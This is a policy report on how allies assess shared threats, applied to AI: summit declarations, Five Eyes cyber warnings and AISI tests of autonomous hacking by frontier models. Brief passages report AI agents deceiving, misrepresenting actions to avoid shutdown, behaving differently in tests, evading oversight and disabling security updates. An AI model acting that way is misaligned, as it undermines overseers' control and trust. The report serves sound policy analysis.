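Since 2010, a testing centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, had examined the products Huawei sold to British operators. In an unusual arrangement, Huawei owned the centre but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work. Few other governments knew the company's equipment in such detail. An oversight board was meant to guarantee the centre's independence, and its successive annual reports criticised the quality of Huawei's engineering.

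Australia and Britain were intelligence partners that shared many secrets about China, but they reached opposite conclusions about Huawei, partly because of a question about network design. Australia excluded Huawei from 5G networks in 2018. Its officials argued that 5G blurs the distinction between a network's core, which manages traffic and sensitive data, and its edge, which connects users through masts and antennas. They therefore thought that keeping Huawei out of the core would not be enough. In January 2020 Britain concluded that the distinction still held, according to Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G*. Britain allowed Huawei into the edge with a market share of up to 35 per cent.

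According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Britain's position gave political cover to European governments that were still undecided. They could reason that if the United States' closest intelligence partner thought it could contain the risk, perhaps they could find a compromise too.

Six months later Britain changed its mind, mainly citing new American export controls rather than new discoveries about Chinese spying. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricted the company's access to American technology. Huawei responded by using stockpiles and designing more of its own chips. In December the NCSC still thought it could oversee the modified products. But in May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that Huawei designed and other companies made with American tools, even in factories outside the United States.

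The NCSC worked through what Huawei might do next:

- It could break American law, which the company and the British government both ruled out.
- It could switch to generic chips, but it would have to redesign complex products around them, and Washington could easily extend the rule to cover those chips as well.
- It could build equipment without American technology, a task that would normally take decades and would leave British testers with unfamiliar tools to examine.
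- It could wait for Washington to relent, which the NCSC thought unlikely.

The new American rule also disrupted the testing that Britain used as a safeguard. The Banbury centre legally belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei apparently could not send it the affected equipment or designs. The NCSC tried to move the centre into a separate legal entity, but the agency no longer considered its January advice appropriate.

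In July 2020 UK ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027, according to the government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Civil Service World's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* reported that the restrictions on Huawei would delay 5G by up to three years and cost up to £2 billion, with the July ban accounting for one of those years and up to half a billion pounds. Ministers may have been responding to more than technical advice, since Conservative MPs were rebelling against the January decision and relations with China had worsened over Hong Kong and the pandemic.

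Germany moved more slowly. Its operators used a lot of Huawei equipment, and its exporters sold heavily to China. In 2024 operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace critical management software in the rest by the end of 2029. Australia, Britain and Germany all came to regard Huawei as a security risk, but their deadlines for acting were about a decade apart.

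### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia might be preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Britain had seen most of the American material and had sources of its own. In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members in Brussels. Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment, according to *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College (Jones, 2026). French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and whether it had enough troops to occupy the country. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or an attempt at intimidation.

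The doubters had the most visible evidence. France had the same information about the troops but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head", Étienne de Poncins, then its ambassador to Ukraine, said later. His account appears in the Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews. A British defence intelligence official remembered that the French and Germans began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British began by asking why he wouldn't.

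Russia's troops on the Ukrainian border were weaker evidence of a planned invasion than they seemed, because a leader who only wanted to frighten Ukraine into concessions would also have moved an army there. Other details better distinguished an invasion from a bluff, such as the blood supplies Russia sent towards the border, its efforts to enlarge its reserves and its plans for a new political order in Ukraine.

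Much of that information was also the hardest to share. The United States disclosed far more than usual, but often concealed where the most sensitive reports came from. One European foreign minister recalled the message as "You have to take our word for it." The minister told Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, of having believed the Americans about Iraq in 2003. John Foreman, then Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, also blamed Iraq for the mistrust. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because most of the senior French officials of 2022 had been far from power in 2003, and France had since worked closely with American and British intelligence against terrorism.

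Poland is a useful test of Walt's claim about distance. It borders Ukraine and has long been among Russia's harshest critics, but its intelligence service also doubted that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion. The service had good information about the Russian units in Belarus, many of them made up of recent conscripts who were short of fuel and ammunition, and thought they were a diversion. It changed its assessment in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about those troops.

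According to Jones, Washington and the sceptical allies agreed after about a month of briefings to start planning in case the Americans were right. The agreement let each government keep its own view of how likely that was.

Historians disagree about how much the disclosures achieved. An assessment from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, judged them decidedly successful in easing allies' doubts and in starting to prepare a joint response. The claim about the joint response is easier to accept than the one about doubts, because Paris and Berlin still rejected the idea of a full-scale attack on Kyiv in the final hours, according to the Taipei Times. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, was in the city when the missiles struck, and Polish intelligence had to help him get out. Michaels noted in *Caught off guard?* that the blame is disputed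 even within Germany. Critics say the BND failed to warn strongly enough, while its officials say policymakers ignored them.

The argument ended only when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Washington and London had correctly predicted the attack but expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly. American analysts had relied too much on the Russian army's own estimates of its strength, which officers had strong reasons to inflate. The sceptics had correctly thought such a plan would fail, but wrongly inferred that Putin would not try it. A joint assessment might have combined American knowledge of the plan with European doubts about whether it could work.

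### The EU's threat analysis

Most of these disputes began with separate national assessments, but in 2020 the EU tried to start from a common one. Its members were preparing the Strategic Compass, a plan for security and defence, and were divided over their strategic interests. *Defending Europe*, a report from the EU's security think tank, the EUISS, summarises discussions whose participants hoped that a threat analysis would stimulate debate and eventually lead to a common strategic culture.

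*Questions and answers* (2020), published by the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS), explains the method. The civilian and military intelligence services of all 27 members sent material. The EU's joint intelligence unit, the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, wrote a draft and sent it to the services for comments. The final text was based on the services' common understanding, but the EEAS stressed that it was not a "joint and agreed" intelligence product. Ministers discussed its implications only after receiving it.

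This procedure kept diplomats from bargaining over the facts. It also meant that no government had formally committed itself to the conclusions, so each could welcome the analysis and continue as before. Secrecy made that easier. The German government withheld the document even from its own parliament because it had promised confidentiality to the other countries' services.

The analysts did not rank the threats either. They looked five to ten years ahead and covered threats ranging from climate change and migration to terrorism and disruptive technologies. An unranked list can satisfy both Estonia and Portugal, because each finds its own worries on it. But ministers cannot use it to decide what to pay for first, which is much of what they disagree about. The public summary did not name any hostile country. The secret version may well have, but Fiott (2026) observed that many people in the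 EU did not take early assessments of the Russian danger seriously. Ministers adopted the Strategic Compass in March 2022, less than a month after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The war did more than the analysis to bring Europeans together, though it did not produce a single view. Fiott summarised research from Ghent University which found that almost every European country regards Russia as a greater threat than before the invasion. They differ over how great:

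| View of Russia | Examples |
|---|---|
| Acute threat to their territory | Poland, Finland, the Baltic states |
| Main threat to national security | Germany, France, United Kingdom |
| Important threat, but not the dominant one | Belgium, Austria, Bulgaria |
| Threat to European order more than to the country itself | Spain, Italy, Ireland |
| Not a threat | Slovakia, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán |

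Geography predicts these views best, but it cannot explain Slovakia, whose official position changed when Robert Fico returned to power in 2023.

The EU published a new assessment in July 2026, this time as a 20-page public document. It was blunter about Russia and China. It also discussed tensions in the Arctic without mentioning Greenland, which the United States wanted to annex, and Fiott thought this omission damaged its credibility. Although no Americans took part in the assessment, the EU was still unwilling to describe its most important partner as a possible source of danger. Fiott also criticised the document for including vague policy advice, which he thought belonged in a separate strategy.

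### Lessons for AI

The five cases differ in who knew what and in where the allies parted.

| Case | Who held the evidence | Main split | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipeline | All sides knew the trade figures | Kind, response | Washington lifted its sanctions |
| Iraq | National services and UN inspectors | Urgency, response | The search after the war settled only the facts about weapons |
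| Huawei | Britain had unusually good technical access | Response, urgency | American sanctions changed Britain's position; Germany followed slowly |
| Ukraine | Mainly the United States and Britain | Kind (invasion or bluff), urgency | The invasion |
| EU analysis | 27 national services | Urgency | Still open, though the war narrowed it |

Evidence seldom ended disputes between allies. It helped change the Polish government's mind in February 2022, and British engineers revised their advice on Huawei in response to new facts, but the decisive one was an American rule. Better tests of AI models are therefore unlikely to produce agreement unless governments also deal with cost and trust.

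The bargain of late 2021 is probably the most useful precedent. Governments that disagree about how likely a serious AI incident is can still write a joint plan for one and rehearse it. This approach suits precautions that require little sacrifice, but it would not have settled the pipeline dispute, in which one side had to give up gas and the other had no substitute to offer. An ally that asks others to give up a technology should expect the same difficulty.

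Ministers should also preserve analysts' confidence levels when they present the findings. A false alarm can damage a government's credibility for decades, as the Americans discovered when allies doubted their correct warning about Ukraine. This is a reason to publish the evidence behind a warning about AI, including how many independent tests support it. Failing to warn can also damage credibility, as it did for the intelligence services that were sceptical in 2022 that Russia would invade.

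Huawei is the closest technical comparison. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could examine the company's code and supply chain without proving what Beijing intended, and AI testers can likewise examine what a model does without settling whether it has intentions. But the British arrangement worked only as long as Huawei could legally hand over its products. A government that tests a foreign AI model also depends on the developer's cooperation and the laws of the developer's home country.

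Other parts of this history are a poor guide to AI. American and British agencies collected their own evidence about Russia, and commercial satellites let outsiders check some of it. With AI, companies hold much of the evidence, including training records and internal test results. Companies may exaggerate a model's abilities to investors or play down its dangers to regulators, so a government that relies on their figures could repeat the mistake American analysts made when they relied on the Russian army's figures.

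A shared assessment of advanced AI may also need to be finished faster than the one for the Compass. The Council of the EU set out its plans for the Compass in June 2020, and ministers discussed the completed threat analysis in November. Five months is fast for 27 governments considering the next decade, but the Five Eyes agencies said AI was changing cyber risk within months, so the models described in a first draft might be out of date by the final one.

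Events in Iraq and Ukraine eventually showed who had been right about the facts. Disagreement over the risk of losing control of AI may never be settled this way. If no disaster happens, governments could still disagree about whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions worked.

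## What have allied governments agreed in writing about AI risk?

Between November 2023 and July 2026, allied governments endorsed texts setting out their views on AI at six summits: Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi, Évian in France, and Ankara. The first four were about AI and included many countries outside any Western alliance. The last two were regular G7 and NATO summits. The frankest descriptions of danger are in the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul, although AI models have become far more capable since then.

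### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host. They included nine NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but also China. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

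The signatories agreed that AI posed a danger and roughly what kind, but they did not rank the forms it could take. A government that feared only hackers could therefore sign alongside one that feared only losing control of AI systems.

The governments called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and possible remedies, but they did not estimate when any harm might occur. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", where "as appropriate" qualifies "act", the only one of the three commitments that might cost money. They also accepted that policies could differ according to national circumstances and laws. Still, their agenda began with building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which is close to a plan for a shared threat assessment.

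A smaller group went further at the same summit. In *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair, leaders of ten countries and the EU joined major AI companies in recognising the importance of bringing governments and developers together. The ten countries were the United States, eight of its treaty allies, and Singapore; China was not among them.

The same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it with two related texts. The leaders named no specific harm and treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. They were more practical in an annex on safety science, where they stated a shared ambition to develop an international network. They mentioned sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating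 tests together.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that was more specific than Bletchley. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. No later summit text describes loss of control as clearly. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the statement. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did sign, so the ministers were able to agree on specific wording without limiting the meeting to allies.

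The ministers also wanted to define the point at which these risks would become severe. A British press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that 27 nations "commit to work together" on such risks. The ministers themselves wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France.

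### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, does not include those thresholds. Participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they wrote mostly about access to AI, market concentration, jobs and energy. They used the word "urgency" for the need to narrow inequalities. The risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity" (roughly, how far people can rely on what they read and see). They did not mention weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

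Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and 25 of NATO's 32 members, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted that their reasons were apparently opposite.

Britain wanted a stronger text. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a fellow peer five months later, and added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the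 statement. Another minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain had chosen to side with the new American administration, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*.

The United States gave no official reason for not signing the Paris summit statement, though LBC mentioned reports that it objected to some of the wording. At the summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned that partnering with cheap suppliers could mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported. Diplomats would have found it hard to include that threat in a statement they also wanted China to sign.

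A year later, the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit. So did China, Russia and Iran. The text, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times and the words "risk" and "safety" not at all. One sentence resembles a sentence from Bletchley:

- In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to deal with them, was "especially urgent".
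- In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

Diplomats had largely settled the wording of the New Delhi declaration before the summit began. A revised draft sent to EU delegations on 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), was almost identical to the final version but left the number of countries blank. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations initially endorsed the declaration, and that it contained no concrete commitments. Three more countries had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

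### Évian and Ankara

The G7 should find it easier to be frank than a meeting that includes Russia and Iran, and its digital ministers were fairly frank in their declaration of 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026). They recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The Trump administration accepted that wording. The ministers also mentioned design flaws, but not AI systems that evade human oversight.

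Less than three weeks later, the G7's leaders met in Évian and adopted nine statements on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, none of them specifically about AI. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 182 commitments in the statements. The most common subjects were critical minerals, with 35, and international partnerships, with 33.

G7 leaders addressed frontier AI in one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" its opportunities and potential risks, including in the financial sector, while considering productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other.

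The cyber expert group's members come from financial authorities and work on cybersecurity in the finance sector, according to the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025). The leaders therefore gave the work on frontier AI mainly to people who protect banks. They asked nobody to examine what it might mean for hospitals, power grids or biological weapons, though the cybersecurity agencies may choose to discuss some of this. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) had published a statement on AI nine months earlier, encouraging governments to monitor developments and address emerging cyber risks, so some of what the leaders requested was already under way.

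The leaders gave "the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models" as the reason for their request to the group, but did not say which developments they meant. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, a commentary written during the summit, Kirton (2026) described two recent shocks, the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exposed weaknesses in computer systems, and the American order that cut off foreign users. The leaders' phrase could refer to either, so an American official could take it to mean hacking while a French official could take it to mean dependence on the United States.

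Leaders were much more specific when they spoke. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, warned that frontier models could fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes or people who threatened cybersecurity. He announced that the G7 had agreed to work on a platform for democracies to set common standards, which ministers would meet in September to finalise. Leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Neither the platform nor access for trusted partners appears in the leaders' written paragraph on frontier AI.

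The governments may have had too little time to negotiate a text, since Washington had issued its order only three days before the summit. But they may also have agreed on less than Macron suggested. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, attended the leaders' lunch with AI executives. "I think the consensus was we need something," he said in KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

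Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thought the substance of Évian's digital commitments more than made up for their smaller share of the total. He quoted a unanimous agreement on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. That would be useful groundwork for a shared assessment, but the agreement covers methods, not what the leaders feared.

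NATO's leaders wrote even less about AI in Ankara on 8 July. In the declaration from NATO (2026), they named Russia as a long-term threat and terrorism as a persistent one. They mentioned AI once, when they said the allies were developing a shared military cloud and "adopting powerful AI models". A separate summary of the summit by NATO (2026) also presents technology as something to buy and adopt faster.

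The allies could give specific figures when they agreed. In the same short declaration, they pledged €70 billion in military aid to Ukraine for 2026 and announced more than $50 billion in new procurement.

### Why the wording became weaker

| Text | Harm from AI | Urgency | What signatories undertook | NATO members that signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | Understanding the risks is "especially urgent" | To cooperate and meet again | 9, including US and UK |
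| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | A "broad range of risks" | None | To work towards a safety science network | 6, including US and UK |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI evading oversight | "Pressing need" to consider safety | To work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | 9, including US and UK |
| Paris, Feb 2025 | Inequality, market concentration, harm to information integrity | Urgency about inequality | To continue work on transparency | 25, without US and UK |
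| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | None | Understanding security "remains important" | Nothing beyond voluntary initiatives | 29, including US and UK |
| Évian, June 2026 | "Potential risks", including to finance | Models are advancing rapidly | To have officials discuss risks and share information | 6, including US and UK |
| Ankara, July 2026 | None | None | To adopt AI models | All 32 |

Japan, South Korea and Australia signed all five texts from the AI summits. Japan also adopted the Évian statement as a G7 member, and South Korea supported it as a guest.

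Before the Ankara summit, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO's cyber policy work, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they don't agree on. She expected them to discuss AI on the sidelines instead, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*.

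NATO adopts its declarations by consensus, so one government can block a sentence the other 31 want. Suppose some allies would sign a warning about catastrophic harm, others would accept only a warning about hackers, and one would accept only the phrase "opportunities and challenges". Only the third wording could be signed by all of them. If even that would start an argument, diplomats can leave the subject out.

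Agreeing on wording gets harder with more signatories. If each government independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a particular phrase, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 70 per cent for seven governments (0.95⁷), 19 per cent for 32 and 1 per cent for 86.

But the number of signatories cannot explain the record. Twenty-eight countries accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, while the seven members of the G7 settled for "potential risks" at Évian. Governments influence each other's decisions. A determined host can persuade others to agree, and drafters often remove a phrase in advance because they know one important government will reject it.

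Washington may often have been that government after January 2025, but its position does not explain everything. The Paris statement was weak on security even though the United States did not sign it, and the Trump administration accepted the G7 digital ministers' reference to chemical and biological misuse in May 2026. Hosts also choose the theme. France wanted to discuss AI in the public interest, and India wanted to discuss development. At Évian, the AI paragraph was part of a statement on economic growth, which probably helps explain why the leaders turned to finance ministers.

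Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico before the Ankara summit that AI was "fundamentally changing the threat landscape", yet Estonia's leaders endorsed a declaration without any such warning. The omission suggests that AI was not ready for a joint declaration, but it reveals little about how worried each government was. The declaration does not mention China either, and few would conclude that NATO's members are unconcerned about China. The allies may also have thought that cybersecurity agencies were better placed to deal with AI.

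### What vague texts can still achieve

Officials who negotiate these texts can reply that even a vague sentence can give civil servants permission to meet, hire staff and exchange information. That work may continue after the ministers who approved it have left.

The Seoul summit produced the best example of a written agreement followed by action. The leaders wrote only of an ambition to develop a network, but by May 2026 there was an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The G7's digital ministers planned to include its members in discussions on making different countries' risk assessments easier to compare. The summit was only partly responsible, because the United States, Japan and Singapore had already followed Britain in setting up safety institutes, according to the UK government, but the annex gave those institutes a common purpose. Sixteen AI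 companies also made voluntary safety commitments in connection with the summit, including to take input from governments when setting risk thresholds.

In 2026 the G7's cyber expert group also held an exercise in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on the financial sector in every G7 country, according to the US Treasury. People who have practised together could respond faster to an AI-assisted attack, even if their leaders never agree how likely one is. But the group had existed for years before Évian, so the exercise is better evidence for the value of standing groups than of the leaders' paragraph.

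In support of the G7, Kirton reported that its members had complied with 74 per cent of their summit commitments on AI and quantum computing, and the United States with 76 per cent. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments of the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, average compliance was 91 per cent and American compliance 84 per cent. These figures suggest that governments do not simply forget what they sign. But high compliance could also mean that they promised very little, since officials can keep a promise to "further discuss" a risk just by holding a meeting.

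There has been some follow-up to Évian. In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the outcome on AI was a chair's statement, with a high-level expert group as one option. A chair can usually issue such a statement without every participant approving each sentence. This avoids some of the problems of consensus, but makes the statement weaker evidence that everyone agreed.

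Earlier texts can also serve as a baseline. A diplomat who wants to mention biological weapons can point out that 27 countries already did so in Seoul, and a journalist can ask what happened to the thresholds. But the Paris summit's statement contained no proposals for thresholds, and no signatory faced a formal penalty.

### What a signature proves

The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden but refused to sign the Paris text about three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. The refusal does not necessarily mean that the US government had stopped believing in the dangers it described at Bletchley.

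The new American administration rejected the Paris statement, which did not repeat Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm. Because both the government and the text had changed, the refusal alone does not show whether the United States still accepted that warning. Washington could refuse to sign in Paris without withdrawing its earlier signature, and the United States was still listed on the British government's page on the Bletchley Declaration when the page was updated on 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit.

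The change of government probably mattered more than any change in the evidence. The most prominent new development in those weeks was a cheap and capable AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from which officials learned more about competition with China than about catastrophic accidents. Allies took a risk if they treated America's signature at Bletchley as a lasting judgement of the danger. Intelligence agencies may keep much of their staff and evidence when a president leaves office, but a summit text also reflects the priorities of the politicians who approved it.

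Britain hosted the Bletchley summit but refused to sign the Paris declaration because, by its own account, the text did too little about national security. Counting signatures would therefore be a misleading way to measure concern about AI, since it would rank Britain below Monaco, which signed.

A signature is the strongest evidence of what a government believes when a government that disagreed would have refused to sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of governments that fear catastrophic harm would sign the New Delhi declaration, and so would 90 per cent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a signature should not change anyone's estimate of what a government believes. If the figures for Bletchley were 90 and 60 per cent, the ratio would be 1.5, and an observer who began with even odds that a government feared catastrophic harm would raise the probability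 to 60 per cent. This illustrates why even Bletchley's stronger wording is only modest evidence of what its signatories believe.

The procedure can also be undemanding. The EU's member states approved its endorsement of the Paris statement in writing. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by 6 February, a day after the procedure began and four days before the summit opened. Officials classified the statement as a non-binding instrument, so no government had to change a law, spend money or reconsider its own threat assessment before agreeing.

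## Why did the Five Eyes agree about AI and cyberattacks?

A week after the G7's leaders met in Évian, the heads of six Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies published a much blunter text, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Its three pages are mainly for company boards and executives, who control the budgets for updates and new equipment.

Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for Britain. David Imbordino, who runs cybersecurity at the NSA, and Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), signed for the United States. All except Andersen work for signals intelligence agencies, which intercept communications.

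### What the agencies warned of

The six agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but did not specify what would happen in that time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, took them to mean that models that could supercharge cyberattacks would be publicly released within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) put the attacks themselves months away. The agencies also claimed that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, which could be true even if no attack came.

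They described a race between attackers and defenders. After someone finds a flaw in a program and its maker releases an update to fix it, organisations remain open to attack until they install the update. The update can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to see what changed. AI speeds up both the search for flaws and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), so defenders have less time. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said that in some cases the time to respond had shrunk from days or weeks to hours.

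The agencies recommended five practical steps:

- disconnect systems that don't need outside access
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that suppliers no longer support
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check identities strictly
- rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

The agencies named no AI model or hostile country in their warning, attached no probability to any prediction and cited no test results. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called the text "light on details". Some officials were more forthcoming with journalists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that they partly attributed the urgency to the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models. The agencies would have found it awkward to put Japan, an American ally, next to China in a public warning.

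They also omitted loss of control, although the same six agencies had written about it only weeks earlier.

### The warnings that came before

Britain's NCSC had been forecasting the effect of AI on hacking since January 2024, when it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The agency predicted that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years, mostly by improving familiar techniques. It thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025 and assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI in the meantime.

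The NCSC's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, contains much of what the June statement lacks. Its terms for probability come from an official British scale, on which "unlikely", for example, means roughly 25 to 35 per cent. Its analysts reported that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already fallen to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. They saw a "realistic possibility", or 40 to 50 per cent, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. They considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by then, because skilled hackers would still have to take part, but thought technical surprise was likely.

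The surprise came 11 months later, on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Two days later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published advice. New Zealand's NCSC-NZ followed on 23 April with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). By then much of the June text was already in circulation. The Australians recommended fewer outside connections and daily updates, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security predicted in *Frontier artificial intelligence* that models would "likely exceed industry expectations".

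The agencies relied on each other's work. The Australian and Canadian agencies both cited the British NCSC, and when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reviewed the evidence on 30 April, it relied heavily on a test by Britain's AISI. Their agreement therefore rested partly on one laboratory's work. By June, however, more of the agencies could check for themselves. *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026) reported that Canada's agency got access to Mythos on 2 June. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported that Anthropic was expanding access from about 50 organisations to about 200. New Zealand's NCSC announced in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that it too was using frontier models, but did not name them.

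In May the six agencies had also co-written *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's guide to AI agents, which plan and act without constant human direction. They gave the example of an agent that disables security updates because restarts would interrupt the system it has to keep running. They went further than any summit text since Seoul by warning that some AI systems had shown strategic deception, that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, and that agents might behave differently during tests. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

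Rejecting the idea of loss of control therefore can't be why any of the six left it out of the June statement. In May they had treated misbehaving AI agents as a problem for whoever installs them to manage as part of ordinary IT security, and their June message was about attackers.

### What the tests of Mythos found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

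Real attacks need many such steps in a row, so AISI also built two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in May, in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

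| Model | Complete takeovers of "The Last Ones" | Complete takeovers of "Cooling Tower" (industrial systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute wrote in May that the doubling took "months, not years", which may be the source of the June warning's wording.

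AISI acknowledged weaknesses in these tests. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. Only six of the tasks used to measure the trend would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer use them to find the model's limits.

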